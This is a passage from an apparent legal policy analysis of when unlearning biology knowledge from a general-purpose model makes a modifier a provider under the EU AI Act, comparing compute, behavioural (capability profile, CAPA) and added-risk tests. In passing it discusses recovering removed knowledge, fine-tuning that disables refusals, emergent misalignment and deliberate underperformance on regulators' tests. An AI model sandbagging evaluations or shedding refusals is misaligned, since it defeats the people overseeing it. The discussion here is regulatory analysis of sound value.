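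Under the appendix, evaluators should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations. At least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. As a rule, independent external evaluators must test the model as well. Testing could therefore take a month or more, even if the removal took only an afternoon of computing.

Under the glossary in the European Commission's chapter, one model can have many versions, including versions with different safety mitigations. In risk assessment, "model" generally covers every version that contributes to the systemic risk, including widely used versions and those with few or no mitigations. This limits what case B's developer can gain by removing knowledge late. If it has already published the unedited weights, people will keep using their copies, so the developer must still take that version into account,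 however well the new one performs.

A developer that has never published the unedited version is in a better position, but it must still protect that version's weights from theft until it publishes or securely deletes them. This commitment does not apply if the model is less capable than a model that anyone can already download.

### Models that are similarly safe or safer

The Safety and Security Chapter allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. Signatories assess this separately for each systemic risk. For these comparisons, the European Commission's glossary treats a single version as a model, so a developer can compare its edited version with the unedited one.

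Appendix 2.1 sets three conditions for the reference model. First, it must have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or have gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, in which case the AI Office must also have received its Model Report. Second, the signatory must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The chapter assumes that signatories know this about their own models. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

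Appendix 2.2 then sets the conditions for the edited model:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could come about.
- The edited model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reasonable grounds, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

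The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. If it meets the conditions, it can skip several steps.

| Duty in the Safety and Security Chapter | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model Report before release | Yes | Yes, with reasons for the status |
| Independent external evaluators before release | Yes, if the developer can find qualified ones | No |
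| Free access for external evaluators after release | Yes | No |
| Six-monthly report updates for the most capable models | Yes | No, if the status covers every identified risk |
| Published summary of the Model Report | If needed to assess or reduce risk | No |

An unlearned model looks like an ideal candidate, and for biological risk it should pass the benchmark condition easily. It doesn't matter much if the knowledge can return, because the reference model had that knowledge all along and its risks were acceptable. In the worst case, the edited model is about as dangerous as the reference model.

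The third condition could be harder to meet. If the fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals, the edited model might be safer on biology but less safe on cyberattacks. The developer could then claim the status only for biological risk, and would still have to provide the six-monthly updates. It could also lose the status by releasing the edited model differently, for example if it offered the original only through a filtered online service but published the edited weights because it trusted the removal. The two versions would then differ in their safeguards and in what users can do with them, and if the knowledge returned, no filter would stop anyone from using it.

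A reference model must have acceptable risks, so a developer that removes knowledge because the original model was too dangerous to release cannot use the original as the reference. The lighter treatment is therefore easiest to get when the removal was an extra precaution. A developer whose safety case depends on the removal would need another reference model or have to do the full work.

A reference model can also lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that its risks are not acceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it skipped.

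### What the Code asks of a modifier

The Code sets no threshold at which a changed model becomes a new one, so modifiers have to rely on the Commission's guidelines for that. Signatories have to judge whether changes are "relevant" or "material" to determine which documents and tests they must redo. Measure 1.2 mentions training compute, but only as one possible trigger for lighter evaluations.

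If a modifier has become a provider and signs the Code, its commitments under the European Union's Transparency Chapter cover only the modification. Recital (b) of that chapter sets this limit, in line with recital 109 of the Act.

The European Commission's Safety and Security Chapter has no matching recital. Signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with downstream modifiers, but a modifier that is itself a provider of a model with systemic risk gets no general reduction in its obligations. If the firm in case B were a provider and signed the chapter, it would need a Safety and Security Framework describing how it manages systemic risks across its models. It would have to approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It would then need its own evaluations, external evaluators and a Model Report.

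It would also have to assign responsibility for these risks within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for doing so and covers four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Small and medium-sized firms can give the oversight role to one board member. They can also put less detail in their Model Reports where their size requires it, and ask the AI Office for help finding external evaluators.

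The firm might try to reduce the work by treating the original model as a safe reference. Appendix 2.1 does not restrict this to a signatory's own models, but under the chapter a signatory is assumed to know enough about someone else's model only if it has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. A firm that has only downloaded the weights would probably lack some of this information, such as details of the training data.

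### Can removal take a model out of the systemic-risk class?

None of the Safety and Security Chapter would apply to Case B's developer if its model no longer counted as having systemic risk. When notifying the European Commission, a provider can argue under Article 52(2) that its model exceptionally "does not present, due to its specific characteristics, systemic risks". In paragraphs 33 to 42 of the guidelines, the Commission explains how it will treat such arguments.

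The Commission will consider an argument that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, but the provider must supply evidence strong enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. Benchmark results are the obvious evidence, along with information about the model's size, data and training. The Commission also looks at how far the training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Case B's model used 3.6 times that amount.

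Under paragraph 40, mitigations do not justify excluding a model that has high-impact capabilities, because the model still poses the risks and the provider must keep assessing and reducing them. The provider can count the mitigations towards meeting this Article 55 duty.

Removing biology knowledge could count as either a change in capability or a safety mitigation. A model without the knowledge lacks an ability, and the Code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities among those that can give rise to systemic risk. But the developer removed the knowledge to reduce a risk, which is the purpose of a mitigation. The technique used doesn't settle the classification. The Code treats filtering dangerous texts out of the training data as a safety mitigation, but in the guidelines the Commission wants information about "data curation" as evidence of what a model can do.

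It seems more sensible to ask whether a capable attacker could recover the knowledge. The model lacks the ability if nobody can recover the knowledge with realistic effort, but if some further training brings it back, the model had the ability all along and the removal was a mitigation.

In case B, however, the model stays in the class on either view. High-impact capabilities depend on a comparison with the most advanced models, and the edited model programs, plans and reasons about as well as it did before. The Code also requires providers to examine the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over the model, none of which depends on virology. The model therefore still has high-impact capabilities, with one of its risks reduced, which is the situation in paragraph 40. To take the model out of the class through removal alone, the developer would have to make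 it much worse at most things, and few customers would then want it.

The developer may benefit more from the passage of time than from unlearning, because the Commission does not tie high-impact capabilities to a fixed level and expects the required level to rise as models improve. A model that was among the most advanced at its release could later fall below that level even if no one changes it.

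But it is unclear when the developer could make its case. Article 52(2) lets a developer submit arguments "with its notification", and an unlearning run by the original developer creates no new model to notify. The guidelines describe a later reassessment only for models the Commission has individually designated as having systemic risk. Their providers can request one after six months if they have new reasons, which could include a removal. The guidelines contain no comparable procedure for models classified as having systemic risk because of their training compute.

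If the Commission accepted the provider's argument, the provider's extra duties would end when it learned of the decision. Making the argument does not suspend them. The provider would have to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision changed substantially, which could happen if researchers found a cheap way to restore the knowledge.

If an outside firm became the provider of case B's edited model, the model would still be presumed to have high-impact capabilities under paragraph 70. Unlike the original developer, the firm would have a clear occasion to present arguments, because it must notify the European Commission. It could probably try to rebut the presumption, since the Commission allows this when such a presumption triggered the notification. But it would need to show that the edited model as a whole had fallen behind the most advanced models, and test results on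 virology would not show that.

Even if the original developer's argument succeeded, the firm would have to make the argument again for the edited model. Paragraph 70 would no longer apply, because the original model would have left the class, but the edited model's cumulative compute would still be above 10^25 FLOP.

### Models from before August 2025

The European Commission applies the transition period for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 to their entire lifecycle. A developer that released a model in June 2025 could therefore have removed knowledge from it in 2026 and still had until August 2027 to comply, because it would count as the same model. If another party had modified that model in 2026 heavily enough to become a provider, it would have placed a new model on the market and would apparently have had to comply at once.

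Under paragraph 111, providers of these older models do not always have to retrain them or make them unlearn material, for example where information about the training data is missing. They must disclose and justify each such case in their copyright policy and their public summary of training content.

Where the disclosure has to be made suggests that the Commission was thinking of copyright. If so, case B's developer could not use the concession to justify leaving dangerous biological knowledge in an old model, because the developer's duty to reduce systemic risk comes from Article 55. The developer would be safer treating the concession as irrelevant to that duty.

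The paragraph is only weak evidence that the Commission expects unlearning from providers outside the exceptions, because it grants a concession and nothing else in the guidelines sets out a general duty to unlearn. Providers of newer models have no equivalent text to rely on. The Commission invites those who expect difficulties to contact the AI Office.

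## The case for deciding by measured behaviour

Removing knowledge from a model can change its answers to hundreds of questions, even when the removal uses very little compute. A regulator could therefore ignore the compute, test the original and edited models, and compare the results. Pacchiardi and colleagues worked out how to do this in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.

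The study is external and does not represent the Commission's position. The Joint Research Centre released it with five related studies in October 2025 and reports that the work behind them informed the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines include a compute test but no behavioural test. Because the compute figure is only an indication, the AI Office or a court could still use behavioural test results as evidence that an edit that used little compute was significant.

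Pacchiardi and colleagues hold that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They propose behaviour as one relevant consideration, perhaps among several. Storing a model in another file format or running it on different chips does not change its behaviour. They list fine-tuning, pruning and unlearning among the changes that do. They note that fine-tuning a model to forget chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge might affect whether it counts as a model with systemic risk, but they do not pursue that question.

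Definitions alone do not settle how much change makes a new model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters and architecture. Under that definition, every unlearning run changes the model, however slightly. A regulator can at least measure how much a model's behaviour has changed.

### Comparing capability profiles

A capability profile records how hard a task a model can handle in each of several broad abilities. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such profiles to decide whether a model is general-purpose. It starts with 14 abilities and keeps four: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.

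They recommend measuring these abilities with ADeLe, a set of 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had an AI model rate each question from 0 to 5 on 18 kinds of demand, and five people checked a sample of the ratings. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people can answer a question at one level as at the level below.

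A model's level in an ability is the demand at which it answers half the questions correctly. Evaluators leave out questions that demand more of another ability than of the one they are measuring. For example, when they measure reasoning at level 2, they drop a question that needs level 4 biology, because a wrong answer might only show that the model doesn't know the biology.

Pacchiardi and colleagues would produce a profile for the original and one for the edited model, then calculate the distance between them. They prefer the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences:

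L1 = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Here a₁ to a₄ are the original model's levels in the four abilities, and b₁ to b₄ are the edited model's. The alternative is the L-infinity distance, which is the largest single difference:

L∞ = max(|a₁ − b₁|, |a₂ − b₂|, |a₃ − b₃|, |a₄ − b₄|)

They prefer L1 because it adds up successive changes. If one edit lowers comprehension by 0.3 and a later one lowers reasoning by 0.3, the L1 distance from the original is 0.6, while the L-infinity distance stays at 0.3. A company could therefore make many moderate changes without producing a large L-infinity distance. Changes add up under L1 only if later edits don't reverse earlier ones, but that seems right for this purpose, since a model whose abilities have returned to their old levels has not changed much overall.

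### Comparing individual answers

Two models that get about the same share of questions right at every level of difficulty can have identical profiles and still answer many questions differently. To detect such differences, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which compares two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed CAPA for another purpose. They wanted to know whether AI models that grade other models favour those similar to themselves, and found that they do. They needed to correct for chance because two accurate models often agree simply by both being right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. The formula is:

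κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities:

c_obs = (1/n) × Σₓ Σᵢ p₁(oᵢ) × p₂(oᵢ)

The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

c_exp = m₁ × m₂ + (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂) × (1/n) × Σₓ 1/(kₓ − 1)

- κ is the CAPA score.
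- n is the number of questions, and x stands for one question.
- oᵢ is one of the answer options for question x, and kₓ is the number of options.
- p₁(oᵢ) and p₂(oᵢ) are the probabilities that model 1 and model 2 give to that option.
- m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that each model gives to the correct option.

The sum over x covers all questions, and the sum over i covers the options of each question. The last fraction contains kₓ − 1, the number of wrong options, because an independent model would spread its remaining probability evenly among them. The Joint Research Centre study misprints this term. The maximum score is 1. A score of 0 means the models agree as much as independent models would, and a negative score means they agree less.

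If the probabilities are unavailable, evaluators can assign a probability of 1 to the option each model chose and 0 to the others. Then c_obs is the share of questions on which both models chose the same option, and m₁ and m₂ are the models' accuracies.

This simpler version may suit a regulator better because it always gives an exact copy of a model a score of 1, provided the model isn't right on every question. With the full version, an exact copy can score 0. This happens if the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 and each of three wrong options 0.1 on every question, because c_obs and c_exp are then both 0.52. Real models are more certain on some questions than on others, so the problem is rarely this extreme. But a regulator using the full version would have to calculate the original model's score against itself before interpreting any other score. The simpler version's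 drawback is that it discards the information in the probabilities, which is why Goel and colleagues designed CAPA to use them.

### Both measures in case A

Suppose the firm in case A tests its model before and after removing the biology knowledge. All the numbers in this example are invented. The capability profiles look like this:

| Ability | Original model | Edited model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
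| Attention and search | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Comprehension and expression | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The L1 distance is 0.2 and the L-infinity distance is 0.1. For comparison, Burden and colleagues report averages over the four abilities of 2.63 for Meta's LLaMA-3.2-11B-Instruct and 3.63 for the larger LLaMA-3.2-90B-Instruct. The L1 distance between those two models is therefore at least 4, or 20 times the L1 distance in the example.

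The firm also gives both models two multiple-choice tests, one on general subjects and one on dangerous biology. Each test has 1,000 questions with four options, and the firm records only the chosen answers.

| | General test | Biology test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model's accuracy | 75% | 80% |
| Edited model's accuracy | 74% | 28% |
| Questions with the same answer | 950 | 300 |
| Expected agreement (c_exp) | 0.577 | 0.272 |
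| CAPA | 0.88 | 0.04 |

For the biology test, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.72 × 1/3, or 0.272. CAPA is then (0.3 − 0.272) / (1 − 0.272), or about 0.04. The edited model answers 700 of the 1,000 questions differently from the original, and the 300 matching answers are close to the number expected by chance.

If a regulator treated a model as new when the L1 distance exceeded 1, the firm would not be a provider. If the test were instead a CAPA below 0.5, the firm would be a provider on the biology questions but not on the general ones. The outcome in case A therefore depends on the measure and, for CAPA, on the questions. The same scores would give the same results in case B, because neither measure depends on the size of the model. But if the firm counted as a provider in case B, it would have to take on all the duties for models with systemic risk because of an edit that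 made the model less dangerous.

### Broad profiles and narrow dangers

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles, mainly because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can perform. A regulator would need an impractically large collection of tests to judge overall behaviour from individual answers, because a small collection would represent only a few subjects. Profiles depend less on the choice of questions and help predict how a model will perform on unfamiliar tasks. The regulator could also reuse results from its earlier assessment of whether the model was general-purpose.

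That last advantage has mostly disappeared, because the Commission normally classifies general-purpose models by compute and has no profiles to reuse. The other reasons are good if the question is whether a model has become more or less general. But the Commission's standard also covers significant changes in capabilities and systemic risk, and a change in either can be narrow.

If a firm did the opposite of case A and trained a model on detailed virology until the model could help someone make a virus spread more easily, the four broad abilities might hardly change, in which case the firm would not become a provider under the L1 distance. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model that improves only at a few specific tasks would not count as new under their preferred measure. That result is probably right for a maker of office software, but it is hard to defend when the tasks involve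 dangerous biology.

The Joint Research Centre researchers kept only four of ADeLe's 18 scales to make their method easier to apply. They expected only a minor loss of sensitivity, but the loss is not minor when knowledge is removed. Zhou and colleagues, who include all four of these researchers, added five knowledge scales to ADeLe because general abilities did not account for performance in the sciences and humanities. Leaving out questions that demand more of something other than the ability being measured reduces sensitivity further, because it excludes many of the questions an unlearned model would fail.

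Adding the scale for natural sciences would help somewhat, but that scale also covers physics, chemistry, astronomy and ecology, so a model could lose nearly all its virology and still score well. A regulator worried about dangerous biology needs a test of that subject specifically. To assess a removal, the regulator may not need CAPA, because a fall in accuracy from 80% to 28% is easier to understand than a CAPA score and shows the direction of the change. CAPA is more useful when two models are about equally accurate but make different mistakes.

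A model can also become more dangerous without gaining any ability, for instance if fine-tuning makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding such propensities to the profile, but leave this for future work. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) addresses how to measure propensities and uses ADeLe's demand ratings. A propensity profile would help the firm in case A check that its edit had not weakened refusals on other subjects.

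### Why the study sets no threshold

Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers. They see no technically correct value and lacked data on how many modified models would count as new at each threshold. A threshold is still necessary because even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on incorrect medical advice and measured how often it told users in urgent situations to seek immediate care. They had set the threshold for a shift in behaviour at a change of more than 10 percentage points. The rate started at 29% and fell by more than that.

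But the test included only 93 urgent scenarios, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 8.6 to 29 points, so the true change could have been slightly below the threshold. A firm could plausibly dispute a finding that made it a provider on the basis of so few questions. A legal test would therefore also need a minimum number of questions and a rule on who bears the uncertainty.

Ciaperoni and colleagues also trained a second copy in the same way on correct medical advice, as a placebo, and found no significant change. The firm in case A could similarly fine-tune a copy on harmless biology texts. If that copy also lost many of its answers, the training procedure would have caused at least some of the loss, not just the choice of what to remove.

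One objection to relying on measurement alone is that it describes a change without explaining it, and a model that passes an audit may fail after a minor update. This is a serious concern with removals, since a low score does not show whether the knowledge is gone or merely hard to reach. It matters less for provider status if the legal test is only how differently the model behaves on release.

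CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper produced with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, proposes similar measures for high-risk AI systems. It lists unlearning among the changes that may alter a system's risks, and recommends that guidance refer to significant changes in performance, with numerical thresholds where feasible. It also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. For general-purpose models, L1 would suit such a check well, because a regulator could compare the latest version directly with the first.

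The regulator would also have to decide whose changes to measure. Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate their question with a provider that develops a new version of its own model. The Commission's guidelines normally treat such a version as the same model, so a behavioural test consistent with them would have to apply only to changes made by anyone other than the original provider.

### Who pays for the tests, and who chooses them

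A firm can apply the one-third test with simple arithmetic. Under a behavioural test, every firm would have to evaluate two models before it knew whether it had any duties, even if its edit turned out to be insignificant. Pacchiardi and colleagues themselves expect the work to be "moderately burdensome" unless researchers find reliable shortcuts, such as predicting the change from the compute or data a firm used.

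Testing should take little compute. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it. If each of ADeLe's 16,108 questions took 1,000 tokens, testing both models would need about a tenth of the compute of an edit that used 100 million tokens. Models that write long chains of reasoning would need more. Zhou and colleagues have also published their software and found that ADeLe-Light, a smaller version of ADeLe, gives consistent results. A small firm would probably spend more on staff who can run the tests properly and defend the results than on computing.

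Original developers could do part of the testing. Hacker and Holweg propose that the developer test the base model on standard benchmarks and the modifier test the changed model in its intended setting. They also want simplified compliance for small and medium-sized firms. In cases A and B, the firms can test the original themselves because they have its weights. A firm that removes knowledge has to test the result anyway to find out whether the removal worked, so it only needs to keep both models' answers to compare them.

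Choosing the questions is a harder problem. In the example, the firm could avoid provider status by submitting only the general test and not the biology test. The regulator would therefore have to prescribe the tests, at least for dangerous subjects. But if it published the questions, firms could train their models on them. Burden and colleagues recommend updating test sets regularly and guarding against deliberate underperformance. They also warn that companies might exploit small differences near a threshold.

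How a test is scored can matter as much as its subject. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend looking only at the probabilities of the option labels, such as A, B, C and D, and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose refusal training leaves a model with a 98% probability of declining to answer a biology question, 1.6% for the correct label and 0.4% for the others. After rescaling, the correct label has 80%, which may be what it had before the training. A model trained to refuse could therefore match the original almost perfectly, while one that had undergone unlearning would appear to be new, even though neither would help users who asked. To avoid this, evaluators would have to count refusals separately or include questions that call for written answers.

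### Losses and gains

L1 and L-infinity use absolute differences, so a loss of ability counts as much as an equal gain. CAPA doesn't distinguish gains from losses either. A firm that makes a model safer could therefore become a provider as easily as one that makes it more dangerous. To avoid this, the firm might release the model unedited.

Ignoring the direction of a change has some precedent. CERRE reads the Act's definition of a substantial modification, which applies to high-risk systems, as neutral on direction, so a change can count even if it takes the system out of the high-risk class. There are also practical reasons to ignore direction, since customers need to know what a model has lost and a safety edit may have side effects. These practical reasons justify telling customers about the edit, but they are much weaker grounds for requiring a full safety programme from the firm in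 case B.

The regulator could take account of whether each test score rose or fell, and set a higher threshold for losses than for gains. Pacchiardi and colleagues give this some support in their discussion of indirect measures, noting that adding skills or knowledge is much harder than removing them, so the intended direction of a change should matter. But risk does not always rise and fall with test scores. A model that gets better at recognising dangerous requests becomes safer, while one that loses its knowledge of laboratory precautions may become more dangerous. To treat safety edits differently, the regulator would have to assess how each change affects risk.

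## The case for counting only added risk

A regulator could limit new duties to modifiers whose changes add a hazard or raise an existing risk. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a model's ability to explain how to alter a virus. Risk also depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. If the removal in case A works as intended, the edited model has one fewer hazard and is no riskier in other ways, so the firm would not become a provider. The firm in case B would not become one either.

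The added-risk test is also strict about edits that make a model more dangerous. Suppose a firm trains case A's model on a few million tokens so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The one-third test would miss this edit, and a capability profile might miss it too. Under the added-risk test, the firm would become a provider because anyone could get dangerous answers just by asking.

Under this test, as with the Code's safe reference models, it matters less whether the removal erased the knowledge or only hid it. An attacker who restores the knowledge only returns the model to its original level of danger. The distinction matters more when people trust the removal too much. If a customer switches off its own biology filter because it believes the knowledge is gone, a shallow removal could leave its product more dangerous than before.

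### The basis in EU product law

EU product law mostly regulates goods when they first go on sale, so it needs a rule for goods that somebody changes later. The general rule is in the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product legislation. The European Commission quotes it in the draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act that it published in March 2026. An altered product counts as new if it meets three conditions:

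- The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
- Somebody makes the product available or, where the relevant law covers this, puts it into service.

The firm in case A probably meets the first condition, because its model does much worse on virology and the original developer did not plan for that. It meets the third condition by offering the model. The result therefore depends on the second condition, which a removal without side effects does not meet.

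However, the second condition covers changes in the nature of the hazard as well as increases in risk. For example, converting a gas heater to electricity removes the danger of a leak but introduces the danger of an electric shock. The heater could therefore count as new even if it is safer overall. For the same reason, removing knowledge from a model could create a new model if it prevents one kind of harm but causes another.

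The General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer products, has a similar rule. As Hacker and Holweg summarise it, a change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original risk assessment, it changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk, and someone other than the end user made it. The Commission considers that the regulation covers software and apps, though the regulation's definition of a product does not mention them.

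The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has a narrower definition. Under Article 3(16), a physical or digital change to a machine is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. The hazard or risk must also require either added guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Slowing down a factory press is not a substantial modification, but speeding it up probably is if the factory then has to add a light barrier and alter the emergency stop.

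The case for counting only added risk rests on analogy, because none of these rules governs when a general-purpose model becomes new. The AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" only for high-risk systems, in Article 3(23). The analogy is reasonable, since the Act is largely a product safety law and borrows terms such as "placing on the market" from older product safety laws. But the Commission, which also wrote the Blue Guide, chose not to copy the condition about hazard and risk into its guidelines for models. Those guidelines refer instead to any significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

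### Security updates that lower risk

The Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity rules for hardware and software, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Under Article 3(30), a change is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. This definition does not distinguish between changes that raise risk and changes that lower it.

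Under Recital 39 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a security update designed to lower cybersecurity risk is not a substantial modification if the product's intended purpose stays the same. This can hold even if the update changes the product's functions or performance, provided that those changes are made solely to lower the risk.

A security update is the closest parallel in EU law to a safety edit, because both can remove something a product could do. In one example from the European Commission's draft guidance, a manufacturer disables unused network ports, tightens firewall rules and makes a second login step compulsory. The Commission does not consider the product substantially modified, even though some users may find it less convenient.

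The European Commission adopted its final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance is non-binding (European Commission, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). According to the final wording quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), a security update is not a substantial modification if it leaves the intended purpose unchanged and introduces no new cybersecurity risks, "even where that update may introduce significant technical changes". The Commission's draft did not include the quoted words.

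A small change can be substantial for the same reason. In another of the draft's examples, a manufacturer adds a "remember me" option that stores login tokens on the user's device. The feature is minor, but attackers could steal the tokens, and the manufacturer had not assessed that risk. SKW Schwarz's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance, also concludes that the deciding factor is cybersecurity risk, not the scope of the update. The Commission therefore judges software changes by their security risk rather than their size, but it still uses a measure of size, compute, for changes to general-purpose models.

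The draft suggests that a manufacturer check whether an update opens new routes for an attack, enables new kinds of attack, makes known attacks more likely, or makes their consequences worse. The firm in case A could ask the same questions about misuse of its model. A clean removal should do none of these. But if the fine-tuning made the model less likely to refuse requests about chemical weapons, it would make a known kind of misuse more likely.

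An update can count as substantial even if its purpose is good. The European Commission gives the example of a program that encrypts files on the user's computer. To fix a flaw, the manufacturer removes this function and makes users upload their files to a remote service for encryption. The update is substantial because the product now does something different. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the final guidance also covers security updates that increase existing risks in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen, for example by materially altering data flows. A comparable safety edit would remove a model's biology knowledge and make it forward biology questions to an outside service, sending users' questions off their own machines.

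The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) welcomes the final text because it makes routine security fixes less likely to bring disproportionate burdens. The coalition had lobbied for such changes. The same concern applies to unlearning, since a company that must redo its compliance work after every fix has a reason to make fewer fixes.

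The parallel is weaker in one respect, because the Cyber Resilience Act compares an update with an earlier risk assessment and a defined purpose, and a general-purpose model may have neither. CERRE notes that general-purpose AI systems usually lack an initial conformity assessment to compare changes against. In case A, the original developer did not have to assess the model's risks because the model has no systemic risk. The firm can test the original weights instead, but it has to decide for itself which risks to look for.

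Security updates also usually come from the original manufacturer, which remains responsible for the product whether or not the update is substantial. In case A, an outsider makes the change, and if that edit does not count, nobody may be responsible for checking the edited model.

### Hacker and Holweg's hybrid test

Hacker and Holweg designed their test for outsiders who modify general-purpose models. They first consider treating all fine-tuning as substantial unless thorough testing shows that the risks are materially the same. This fits the AI Act's logic, but many small firms could not do the testing. They then consider relying on compute alone, which is much simpler but misses small edits with large effects. For example, fine-tuning on a small amount of data can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model behaves badly in ways its trainers did not expect.

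Hacker and Holweg propose "compute and consequence scanning", under which a modifier counts as a provider if it exceeds the one-third compute threshold or if a scan of the likely consequences finds a major new or increased risk. In either case, the modifier is exempt if it has extensive evidence to the contrary. Hacker and Holweg accept that one third is a high threshold, but think it justifiable if modifiers always do the scan as well.

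The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, a method manufacturers use to find faults before they cause harm. A team lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them by how severe, how frequent and how hard to notice each failure would be. In case A, the list might include weaker refusals on other subjects and wrong answers to ordinary medical questions. The wrong answers may be hard to notice, because a model that has lost some knowledge can still answer confidently.

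The table shows how they classify common changes.

| Change | Usual result | What could alter the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding a filter or system prompt | Not substantial | A prompt that tells the model to produce hate speech |
| Letting the model look up documents | Not substantial | Documents from a nuclear oversight agency |
| Light fine-tuning | Not substantial | Biased or extremist training data |
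| Fine-tuning on large datasets or for a new field | Substantial | Extensive evidence that the risks have not grown |
| Training from human or AI feedback | Substantial | Tests showing that the risks are stable |
| Changing weights to disable refusals | Substantial | None given |

In training from feedback, people or another AI model rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored well. Hacker and Holweg describe a chatbot whose developers left psychological warning signs out of this training, so it sometimes gives suicidal advice. They regard such training as generally substantial because it can change how a model weighs competing values. It can also take a lot of compute. They cite an estimate that all the training after the main run may have made up 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1.

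They do not classify unlearning. The edits in cases A and B use so little compute that they look like light fine-tuning, which does not count as substantial unless the scan finds a major risk. A pruned model would probably get the same result, unless the deleted weights were also responsible for refusals.

Refusal training is a more awkward case because its classification depends on the training method. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand example refusals counts as light fine-tuning, but teaching the same refusals through feedback counts as a substantial change unless tests show otherwise. Two firms could produce models that decline the same questions, yet only one would have to prove that it was not a provider. This distinction is hard to reconcile with Hacker and Holweg's principle that a modification is substantial when it makes the risks substantially worse. It makes more sense as a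 rule about the burden of proof, because feedback can affect a model's answers on many subjects. Even so, it would make some safety edits more expensive than others for little reason.

Hacker and Holweg's test could help the firm in case B, because Article 55 would apply only if the changed behaviour relates to systemic risks. A change in other risks would bring only the duties in Articles 53 and 54. If case B's edit made the model worse at ordinary medical questions without making large-scale harm more likely, the firm would need documentation and copyright measures but no safety programme.

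Hacker and Holweg also make an argument that would make both firms providers regardless of what the edit did. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name or trademark on somebody else's high-risk system becomes its provider. They would extend this rule to general-purpose models, because the company is lending its reputation to the model. They suggest that a company can avoid this by choosing an invented name that does not imply it helped develop the model. This is a doubtful reading of the current law, because Article 25 covers only high-risk systems and putting a name on a model is not enough to meet the Act's definition of a model provider.

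### Liability without provider status

Even a firm that is not a provider may have to pay for harm its edit causes. The revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation for defective products without proving that anyone was careless. It expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models do not govern liability, so the one-third test does not protect a firm from a claim.

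The Directive covers death and personal injury, damage to consumers' property, and the destruction or corruption of their data. National law covers most other harm, such as discrimination or defamation, and liability there usually depends on whether the company took reasonable care. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to look to the AI Act when deciding what care a company should have taken.

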